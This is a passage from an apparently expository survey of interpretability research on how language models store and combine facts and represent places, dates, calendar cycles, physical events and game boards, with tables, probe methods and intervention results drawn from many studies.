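The table gives the average layer where each name first became readable. "Failures" are questions that the model got wrong although it could answer both halves separately.

| Model | Layers | Lennon, correct answers | Lennon, failures | Ono, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
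| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the intermediate answer appeared before the final one. Biran and colleagues propose that the model sometimes reaches the intermediate answer too late, after it has passed the layers that hold the next fact. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that, for single facts in Llama 3.1 8B, the subject's vectors were ready by about layer 5 on average. Those early layers can process "John Lennon" if his name is in the prompt, but if the model has to infer him, it may not do so until layer 9 or 12, and only the layers above can then supply his wife's name.

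The timings alone only weakly support this explanation. The intermediate answer appeared later in failures than in successes for only four of the six models, and the difference was sometimes tiny. Patchscopes also detected the intermediate answer in only 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether the final answer was correct.

Biran and colleagues therefore tested the idea with an intervention called back-patching. They copied a vector from a later layer into the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue from there. The vector for Lennon could then pass through layers it had not been through before. In up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the best layers for each question by checking the results against the right answer. The extra processing might also help for reasons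 unrelated to where a fact is stored.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found the same two steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the attribution graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time.

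Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", so it must have been using the state to find the capital. However, this is one chosen example, and they say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

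### Intermediate answers that the model never writes

A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee and colleagues, tested more of these unspoken steps. It reads activations with a refinement of the logit lens, called the Jacobian lens:

softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here h and W_U are the same as in the logit lens, and "norm" is the model's usual normalisation. The new term, J, is a Jacobian like those Hernandez and colleagues computed for single relations. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 varied texts and over the current and later positions. The lens therefore lists words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

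For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

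Swaps of the intermediate (such as "spider" for "ant") took effect earlier than swaps of the answer (such as "8" for "6"), typically by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it already contained some "8", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers.

Longer calculations use more layers. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 about 8% of the model's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. This makes it plausible that a model can run out of layers before it finishes, as Biran and colleagues suggest, although Opus answered correctly here.

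In another test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position in Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to write. Doing this across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to near zero. Multiple-choice questions were hardly affected, but on open trivia questions the model did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Choosing a correct answer from a list evidently depends less on these directions than producing one does.

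The lens covers only concepts that are a single token in the vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Some swaps may have failed because the lens describes the intermediate concepts badly, or because the model answered those questions by another route. As with GPT-4, outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on the Claude models.

### Facts asked in reverse

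A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig, the Boardwalk, but fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. Lukas Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. They found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not produce A when asked about B.

The associative memory described earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose that a matrix stores the fact with a key k for Oasis and a value v for the Boardwalk, both of length one:

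W = vkᵀ

Reading it with Oasis gives Wk = v(k · k) = v, the Boardwalk. Reading it with the Boardwalk gives

Wv = v(k · v)

If the two vectors are unrelated, k · v is close to zero, and so is the output. If k · v is larger, the output is still a multiple of v, so it points to the Boardwalk again and not to Oasis. To get from the club to the band, the memory needs a second entry, kvᵀ. A sentence that names Oasis first doesn't train the model to do this, because the club has not yet appeared when the model predicts the band. Other texts may state the fact in the opposite order, which would help explain why large models answer many reversed questions correctly.

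Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, and 12 of them recalled fewer of their encoded facts on reversed questions than on direct ones. GPT-5, for example, recalled 74% on reversed questions and 82.9% on direct ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it in one.

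The multiple-choice result shows that the model has stored the fact, but not that it has stored a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Oasis is among the options, so the model could recognise the right answer by starting from the band, retrieving the club in the usual direction, and comparing it with the club in the question.

### Familiar names and fabricated answers

When a model cannot retrieve an answer, it often invents one instead of saying that it doesn't know. Javier Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and showed that these features influence whether a model judges itself able to answer. Lindsey and colleagues later traced how such features interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

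The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologised instead of guessing. The attribution graph suggested that the model declines by default. Features for "can't answer" are active whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

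The interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it output words like "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features for Jordan did not make the model decline. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the graph probably captures only part of the mechanism.

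This mechanism can fail because recognising a person is different from knowing a particular fact about them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active here too, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less famous and one of Lindsey's co-authors, the model declined without any intervention, and activating the known-answer features made it invent a paper. The features apparently responded to Karpathy's name and blocked the default refusal, even though the model could not name a paper he wrote.

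### Why written reasoning can help

Writing out the intermediate step helps a model answer two-step questions. If the model writes "Dallas is in Texas", "Texas" becomes part of its input, and every layer can process it, starting with the first. Back-patching similarly gives the model another chance to process information, but without any writing. Writing out the steps also reduces how much the model has to keep in its activations. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, removing the lens directions harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

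Writing out reasoning also helps with single facts, which is more surprising. In models trained to reason before answering, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as encoded but not directly recalled, but only 5 to 20% of the facts the models had not encoded. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini-3-Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

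Calderon and colleagues favor the explanation that reasoning helps the model retrieve what it has stored. The models became more consistent when they reasoned, so the researchers rule out as the main cause that reasoning produces more varied answers, some of which happen to be right. They think the model is less likely to infer the answer from other facts when a question needs only one step, but they acknowledge that inference could explain part of the difference between encoded and unencoded facts.

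They also cite a separate 2026 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which describes two ways this could work. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, and writing related facts makes the missing one easier to retrieve. In the second case, the model in effect writes its own version of the passage in the encoding test. For a reversed question, it could also write a candidate such as Oasis and then recall where that band first played.

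Written reasoning also reached the right answer for many of the errors that a correct first token had corrected. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, at least one attempt was right for 77% of those errors, compared with 59% of all its errors. This measure requires knowing the answer, though, and a model working alone would have to pick the right attempt out of the 16.

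## How places, dates and object properties are represented

Unlike Merkel's mother tongue, a city's location and a person's date of death can be measured on a scale. Paris is nearer to Brussels than to Tokyo, and a model could represent such distances in its activations instead of storing each location as an isolated fact. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) looked for such a map in the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models.

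### A linear map from activations to coordinates

They compiled three lists of places and three of dated items: historical figures with their years of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and New York Times headlines. They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at its last token. A ridge regression then looked for the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

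Each row of A is the activation vector for one name, and the same row of Y holds its latitude and longitude, or its date. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the regression to memorise individual places.

To predict a location, one multiplies the activation vector by W. Here is an example with invented numbers, using a vector of three numbers instead of the 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. Suppose that the vector for Paris is (1.0, 0.5, 2.0), the latitude weights are (20, 10, 12), and the longitude weights are (−10, 4, 5):

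latitude = 1.0 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 + 2.0 × 12 = 49

longitude = 1.0 × (−10) + 0.5 × 4 + 2.0 × 5 = 2

Paris is at about 48.9° north and 2.4° east, so this prediction is good. The same weights must also give good predictions for every other place, including places not used to fit the regression.

The table shows the accuracy on these left-out names, predicted from activations 60% of the way through each model. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

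| Dataset | Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

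The linear probe's accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A non-linear probe did hardly any better, so most of the readable information is encoded linearly. Asking for the coordinates before giving the name made little difference to accuracy, which fits the enrichment step in factual recall. However, putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy.

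### Leaving out whole countries

A regression could produce this map even if the model represented only which country each place is in. Suppose the activations contain one direction for France and another for Japan. The regression can assign a latitude of 46 to the first and 36 to the second, which puts every place at the centre of its country. The geography would then come from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

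Gurnee and Tegmark recognised this problem and trained more probes, leaving out one country at a time. They measured a prediction's error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted position was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. For the 70B model, the error on a country's places rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe was trained without that country. The error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, close to random guessing, when a New York borough was left out. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference.

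The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents position. They acknowledge that the model could instead have features for a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders.

### How much geography is in word co-occurrence

Places in the same part of the world appear in text alongside similar words. By 2009, researchers had recovered the relative locations of cities from word statistics alone. A map in the activations might therefore reflect only which words tend to occur together.

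*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this objection on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. It replaced the activations with static word vectors, which programs such as GloVe and Word2Vec compute from which words occur near each other. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, and the vector for a name is the average of its words' vectors. These vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Some of the associations that carry this information are easy to recognise. The vectors for eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for western places are closer to those for American universities such as Purdue.

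An average of word vectors is the same for every place called London, so Barenholtz also tested static vectors that each represent a single Wikipedia article. These reached 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, while Llama 2 7B reached about 0.89 and 0.82 on the same items. Llama's median error for places was still much smaller, at 758 km against 2,448 km. The static vectors had one advantage, because each was already matched to the right article, whereas Llama had to identify the place or person from the name.

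A probe can reach a high R² on the world map by getting little more than the country right. Placing every item at the average coordinates of its true country gives an R² of 0.96, better than any of the models. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes correlated at only 0.35 with the true ones. The activations contain somewhat more detail than those predictions showed, since a new probe reached 0.55 after Barenholtz removed everything that country membership could predict. But when the training data left out an entire continent, predictions from every kind of vector were worse than guessing the average position of the left-out places.

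So a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that a model has anything beyond word associations. The model may still have a map, though. A language model learns everything from text, and a map learned from co-occurring words would still be a map if the model used it to answer questions. Barenholtz does not claim that models lack a map, and did not test any model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Whether the model uses the map

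Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether changing a model's internal representation of location affects its output. They trained probes on two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, to predict a city's coordinates from the activations for its name. They then adjusted those activations to move the probe's prediction closer to the true location or further from it. The models became better at predicting the city's country as the next word when the prediction moved closer, and worse when it moved away.

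The improvement seems to have been slight. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) quotes Chen and colleagues as saying that the added spatial information "didn't help much", perhaps because the model was already near its limit. The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret, because a push away from the right location may simply damage the vector's information about the country. Chen and colleagues only varied how well the activations matched the real map. A more telling experiment would give Tokyo the coordinates of Paris and check whether the model then outputs that Tokyo is in France.

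Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on single neurons. They looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found one in Llama 2 7B whose reading correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They held this neuron at a series of fixed values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade in all three examples they show. Switching off another neuron made the model much less likely to predict "Europe" as the next word in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

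These neurons evidently affect the output, but their function may be broader than their labels. The researchers switched off the time neuron and listed the ten passages where the model's prediction worsened most. The next token was part of a year in only two of them, and most of the others were about to give a title.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This keeps Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions, then plotted the activations using one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group showed the seven days in order around a circle and another showed the twelve months.

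If Monday is day 0, then day k lies at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

This puts Monday at (1, 0) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), two sevenths of the way round. The two coordinates of a point on the circle depend on each other. If the first is 1, for example, the second must be 0, so Engels and colleagues treat the circle as one two-dimensional feature instead of two separate one-dimensional features.

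Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word co-occurrence can produce such circles. After adjusting for how common each month's name is, they found that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In a table of these adjusted frequencies, each row is then the row above shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in such a table are waves, so word vectors trained on it have coordinates that are sines and cosines of the time of year. The slowest waves, with one cycle per year, are the largest, and together they trace a circle.

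The same mathematics gives an open curve for historical years, which don't wrap around, and slow waves across the map for places. A linear probe can read a date or a latitude from a few of these waves. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in large language models. When they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" appears with December more often than with August), so the months' relations to those words are enough to recover the circle.

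### Arithmetic on the calendar

Engels and colleagues tested whether models compute with the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having such a representation doesn't guarantee that a model can use it for arithmetic.

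They then moved the activation at "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the vector to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day. The position on the circle is therefore enough to determine which day the later layers use.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by adding ordinary numbers instead of rotating the point, which would take two sevenths of a turn to add two days. Asked what month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where this happens. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, the vector at the last token contained the starting month and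 the number of months to add. Just after it, the vector contained the result.

Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by patching between different kinds of question. Copying the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. The patch produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers with extra hundreds as correct. It also preserved the difference between 9 and 21, which a rotation around a circle of twelve months would have lost because both correspond to September.

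The model represents the sum on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The position on the period-10 circle gives the last digit, and the position on the period-2 circle shows whether the number is odd or even. Steering with probes trained only on ordinary addition could change the answers about months, days and hours, but it had to be ten times the normal strength. Feucht and colleagues traced the calculation to 28 neurons that all four tasks share. The circular arrangement of the answers became readable at the last token only around layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. The two studies are compatible if the model uses the calendar circle to identify the month in the question and ordinary numbers to do the arithmetic.

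### The space between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very early on Monday" moves the vector slightly towards Sunday, while "very late" moves it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, with Monday evening lying between Monday and Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3°, compared with 44 to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

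They then had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector for Wednesday halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far along the part of the difference between "late" and "early" that lies outside the plane of the circle made the prediction up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model evidently represents the time of day outside that plane.

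Gupta and colleagues also moved the vector around the circle in small, equal steps in an early layer. The output changed little while the vector was near a day and quickly between days, as expected if the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle. Days are discrete, so this may not apply to continuous properties such as colour or latitude. But a smooth curve through a few points is not evidence that the model uses the positions between them.

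### Colour, size and direction

Colour is a harder test of what models can learn from text, because people learn it by looking. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' representations of colour terms with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between items in one space with the distances between the same items in the other. The representations partly reflected the perceptual arrangement. Abdou and colleagues thought a complete match unlikely, since the use of colour words depends on much besides perception. Chen and colleagues applied the same method to the locations of 100 countries and found only weak agreement, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2.

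Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3 on colours and directions. Gurnee and Tegmark cite their work, along with Abdou's, as showing that models have representations that reflect colour and space. Patel and Pavlick's evidence differs from Abdou's, though, because researchers can test a closed model like GPT-3 only through its answers. Correct answers about north and east show that the model can work with directions, but not whether its internal representations are arranged like the points of a compass.

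For size, even static word vectors contain a good deal of information. Barenholtz cites a 2022 study by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, which scored words along the direction between two opposites:

size score = w · (large − small)

An object's size can be scored from word vectors alone by measuring how far the object's vector lies along the direction from "small" to "large". Such scores recovered people's ratings of size, danger and temperature. A probe that reads object size from a language model should therefore do better than this calculation before anyone credits the model with more than word associations.

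The co-occurrence objection applies less to relations between objects in a sentence. "The cup is above the book" and "the book is above the cup" contain the same words, so an average of static vectors can't distinguish them. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a three-dimensional subspace for relations such as "above" and "left of". Steering along directions in this subspace produced the intended relation in 74.3% of cases overall and in all 100 cases for "above". Like other steering results, this doesn't show whether the model normally relies on those directions.

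*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested whether models use their spatial features by removing them. Removing the most important ones reduced accuracy by 29% on questions about orientation and by 14.5% on a task that required working out a trajectory, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect. The models seem to use these spatial features, although they kept most of their accuracy without them. Patching in a different spatial state also moved the answers towards the trajectory implied by that state. Patching worked best in layers 14 to 18 and had little effect in the final layers.

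## Whether models represent how physical events unfold

A model may represent that a glass is fragile and that it stands on a table without representing what happens when someone knocks it off. To follow an event, it needs a rule for change as well as a description of the scene:

next state = f(current state, event)

A state could be the positions of all the pieces on a game board or all the planets around a star. The subspace for relations such as "above" and "left of" represents only a state, and *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* acknowledges that it did not study movement.

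The rule f could be general, with one representation of weight, hardness and height for everything that falls. It could also be a large collection of narrow rules, such as "a dropped glass breaks". Both give the right answer for the glass, but their answers differ when the object or setting is unusual.

### Telling the unlikely from the impossible

Anyone who knows how drinks cool also knows that some ways of cooling them won't work. Judgements about which events are possible therefore give indirect evidence about f. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions in the activations that separate four kinds of event:

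- **Probable:** chilling a drink using ice.
- **Improbable:** chilling a drink using snow.
- **Impossible:** chilling a drink using fire, which breaks a law of nature.
- **Inconceivable:** chilling a drink using yesterday, which makes no sense in any world.

They began with pairs of sentences that differ in category but little else, such as baking a cake inside a freezer and baking one inside a sigh. They saved the vector at each sentence's full stop and, as in steering, computed the mean difference to get a direction, v, for each of the six pairs of categories. To classify two new sentences, they compared the dot products of v with each sentence's vector. Suppose v points from impossible to improbable and equals (2, −1). If the vector for the snow sentence is (3, 1) and the one for the fire sentence is (1, 2), the dot products are 5 and 0, so the method correctly classes the snow sentence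 as the improbable one.

The directions also worked on sentences from three other datasets. The impossible events in the original pairs broke laws of physics, but the new ones included biological impossibilities, such as being born with wings. In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions separated the categories as well as the model's probability for the whole sentence did, and sometimes much better. Results for smaller models were mixed.

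Word associations cannot fully explain these results. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, yet the directions still distinguished the sentences in such pairs. They also worked when the nonsensical sentence had the more closely related words, as when a microscope funds research in the nonsensical sentence and a traveller funds it in the other, whereas sentence probability was systematically misleading for these pairs.

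Lepori and colleagues then compared the directions with human judgements. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people gave impossible and inconceivable events essentially the same likelihood, close to zero, but could still tell them apart, so a single scale of likelihood does not capture how people sort events. Lepori and colleagues fitted a regression, with three of their directions as coordinates, to predict what share of people would choose each category. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B, with predictions for events not used to fit the regression.

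| Someone is about to ... | People answering "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

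The directions may not measure possibility as such. The one between impossible and inconceivable correlated mainly with how easily people could picture a sentence.

Some evidence suggests that the directions affect what a model writes. Gemma 2 2B normally continued "Someone fixed the car with a" with words like "screwdriver". Steering towards impossible events produced "broken mirror", among other continuations, and steering towards inconceivable ones produced "smile". The researchers scored these continuations by how improbable they were under the unsteered model. This is a weak test because steering that merely damages the model also makes its text more improbable.

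Even a perfect classifier of this kind would reveal little about how a model represents an event as it unfolds. The classifier can reject baking a cake in a freezer because the model represents that baking needs heat and freezers are cold, even if the model doesn't represent what would happen to the batter.

### Energy in a record of masses and springs

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, had language models continue a record of three masses, joined by two springs, moving back and forth along a line. The prompt lists the masses' positions at 32 to 512 successive moments. The model, usually Qwen3-14B, then predicts the third mass's position for the next 32 moments, while the researchers supply the true positions of the other two. Its predictions became more accurate as the record grew longer.

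The energy of such a system is

E = sum of ½mv² over the masses + sum of ½k(l − d)² over the springs

where m is a mass and v its speed, k is a spring's stiffness, l its natural length and d its current length. The first sum is kinetic energy and the second is potential energy. As the masses swing, energy passes between the two, but the total stays the same. The record contains only positions, so a model that represented energy would have to compute it.

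Song and colleagues saved the residual stream just before the model wrote each position. For every coordinate h of that vector, they calculated the correlation with energy:

ρ = |cov(h, E)| / (σ_h σ_E)

A correlation of 1 means one quantity is an exact linear function of the other, and 0 means no linear relation. The highest correlations grew gradually with the length of the record and far exceeded those with random numbers of similar size. For kinetic and potential energy, the correlations were strongest in the middle layers, and stronger when the model predicted the motion successfully than when it failed.

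However, an activation can correlate with energy while representing something else. With the same masses and springs, wider swings mean more energy, so a coordinate that reflected only the width of the swings would also correlate with energy. Total energy is also constant along each trajectory, so the 20 successful trajectories analysed give only 20 different values to match. With thousands of coordinates to choose from, some will match by chance. Random numbers are a fair comparison only if they too stay constant along each trajectory. The evidence for kinetic and potential energy is firmer because they change from moment to moment.

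Correlation also doesn't show that the model uses the quantity, so Song and colleagues estimated how much each coordinate contributes to the prediction by multiplying its value by the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to that coordinate. In the middle layers, coordinates that correlated more strongly with energy tended to contribute more, but only when the prediction succeeded. This pattern did not hold for position, which suggests that the energy signal is more than numbers copied from the prompt.

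This is still an estimate from a run in which the researchers did not steer the model, because they saw no clear way to build a steering direction for a continuous quantity like energy. If someone found a way, raising the energy should make the model predict wider swings and leave the stiffness of the springs unchanged.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The clearest case of a model tracking a changing state comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A new disc flips any opposing discs it traps in a straight line, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. A disc can therefore change colour many times, and the legal moves depend on the current board.

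Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of earlier moves. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to propose moves that were almost always legal.

The researchers trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did this accurately, but linear ones did poorly. The researchers then changed the activations until the probe read a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board, although the list of moves in its input had not changed. The model must therefore have been using this internal board to choose moves.

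The linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong categories. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A simple calculation shows why colour is then hard to read. Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black whenever s and t are equal. A linear probe computes

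as + bt + c

and should give a positive result for black and a negative one for white. The two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), give a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. If both are positive, c must be positive. The two white cases also add up to 2c, so c would have to be negative as well. No choice of a, b and c works, whereas a probe for "mine" and "yours" only needs to read s.

Because the model represents the board linearly, researchers can change "yours" to "mine" by adding a direction to the activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that this simple edit is enough to change the predicted moves. The edit also answers the concern that a flexible non-linear probe might have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the activations.

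A probe can read the board from a model that does not replay the game. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello-GPT with one layer. This model cannot update the previous board, as a human player would, because the heads in a single layer can read earlier moves but not a board computed at an earlier position. It has to estimate each square from the whole list of moves at once, possibly using many partial rules about which moves tend to flip which squares.

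Othello is also an unusually favourable setting for state tracking. The model trains only on Othello games, the rules have no exceptions, and every prediction depends on the board. But a language model can often predict the next word of ordinary text without representing the whole scene.

### Good predictions without the right map or law

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that the predictions of a transformer trained on taxi routes implied an incoherent street map. In a coherent map, all routes that end at the same corner must allow the same next turns. A model that learned familiar routes separately can break this rule and still predict most turns correctly.

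Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a more general test and applied it to planets. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun:

F = GMm / r²

where G is a constant, M and m are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. An ellipse fitted to past positions can predict where a planet will be next without any reference to force. Accurate predictions therefore cannot show whether a model has found Newton's law.

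Vafa and colleagues used an inductive bias probe, which tests how a model generalises from a small amount of new information. They first trained a transformer on orbits until it predicted them accurately. They then trained it further on a small dataset in which the correct output was the force at each point of a trajectory, and compared its predictions for other points with Newton's law. Many rules can fit a few examples, so these predictions show which regularities the model's earlier training favours.

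Suppose, for example, that the force is 4 at distance 1 and 1 at distance 2. Both of these rules fit:

F = 4/r² and F = 7 − 3r

At distance 4, Newton's rule gives a weak pull of 0.25, while the straight line gives −5, a strong push away from the sun. A model that already represented the orbits in terms of forces should need few examples to apply Newton's rule instead of the straight line.

When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the transformer's predicted forces, they obtained a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that even a model the size of GPT-2, trained on 20 billion tokens, did not learn gravitational forces. The study investigated why, and Song and colleagues summarise its result as showing that building in a few minimal assumptions beforehand can partly overcome this failure.

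The first model may still have had the information needed to calculate forces. It might have represented the shape and speed of each orbit but been unable to learn from a small dataset how to calculate force from them. Either way, it had no ready-made representation of force. The result also makes Qwen's successful spring predictions weaker evidence that it understands mechanics, although the orbit model was far smaller and was not trained on physics textbooks.

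### Social, physical and spatial questions

The EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge) benchmark tests language models on everyday situations. Its 4,374 items cover 11 areas, from social interactions such as helping and deceiving to spatial relations such as left and right. Each item uses pairs of nearly identical contexts and outcomes, so the model has to match the outcome to the context instead of preferring the more familiar words. Anna Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, and all did worse than people. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations.

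That ranking may no longer hold for the strongest models. On the 80-question spatial test in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 92.5%, a difference of one question. Nine of the 16 models made no mistakes on questions about relations between objects. The test is small and its questions differ from EWoK's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

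Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, compared 46 models with 142 people on scenarios closely modelled on EWoK. People picked the correct answer from two options 71% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, while Gemma 4 31B did about as well as people.

### One general model or many local rules

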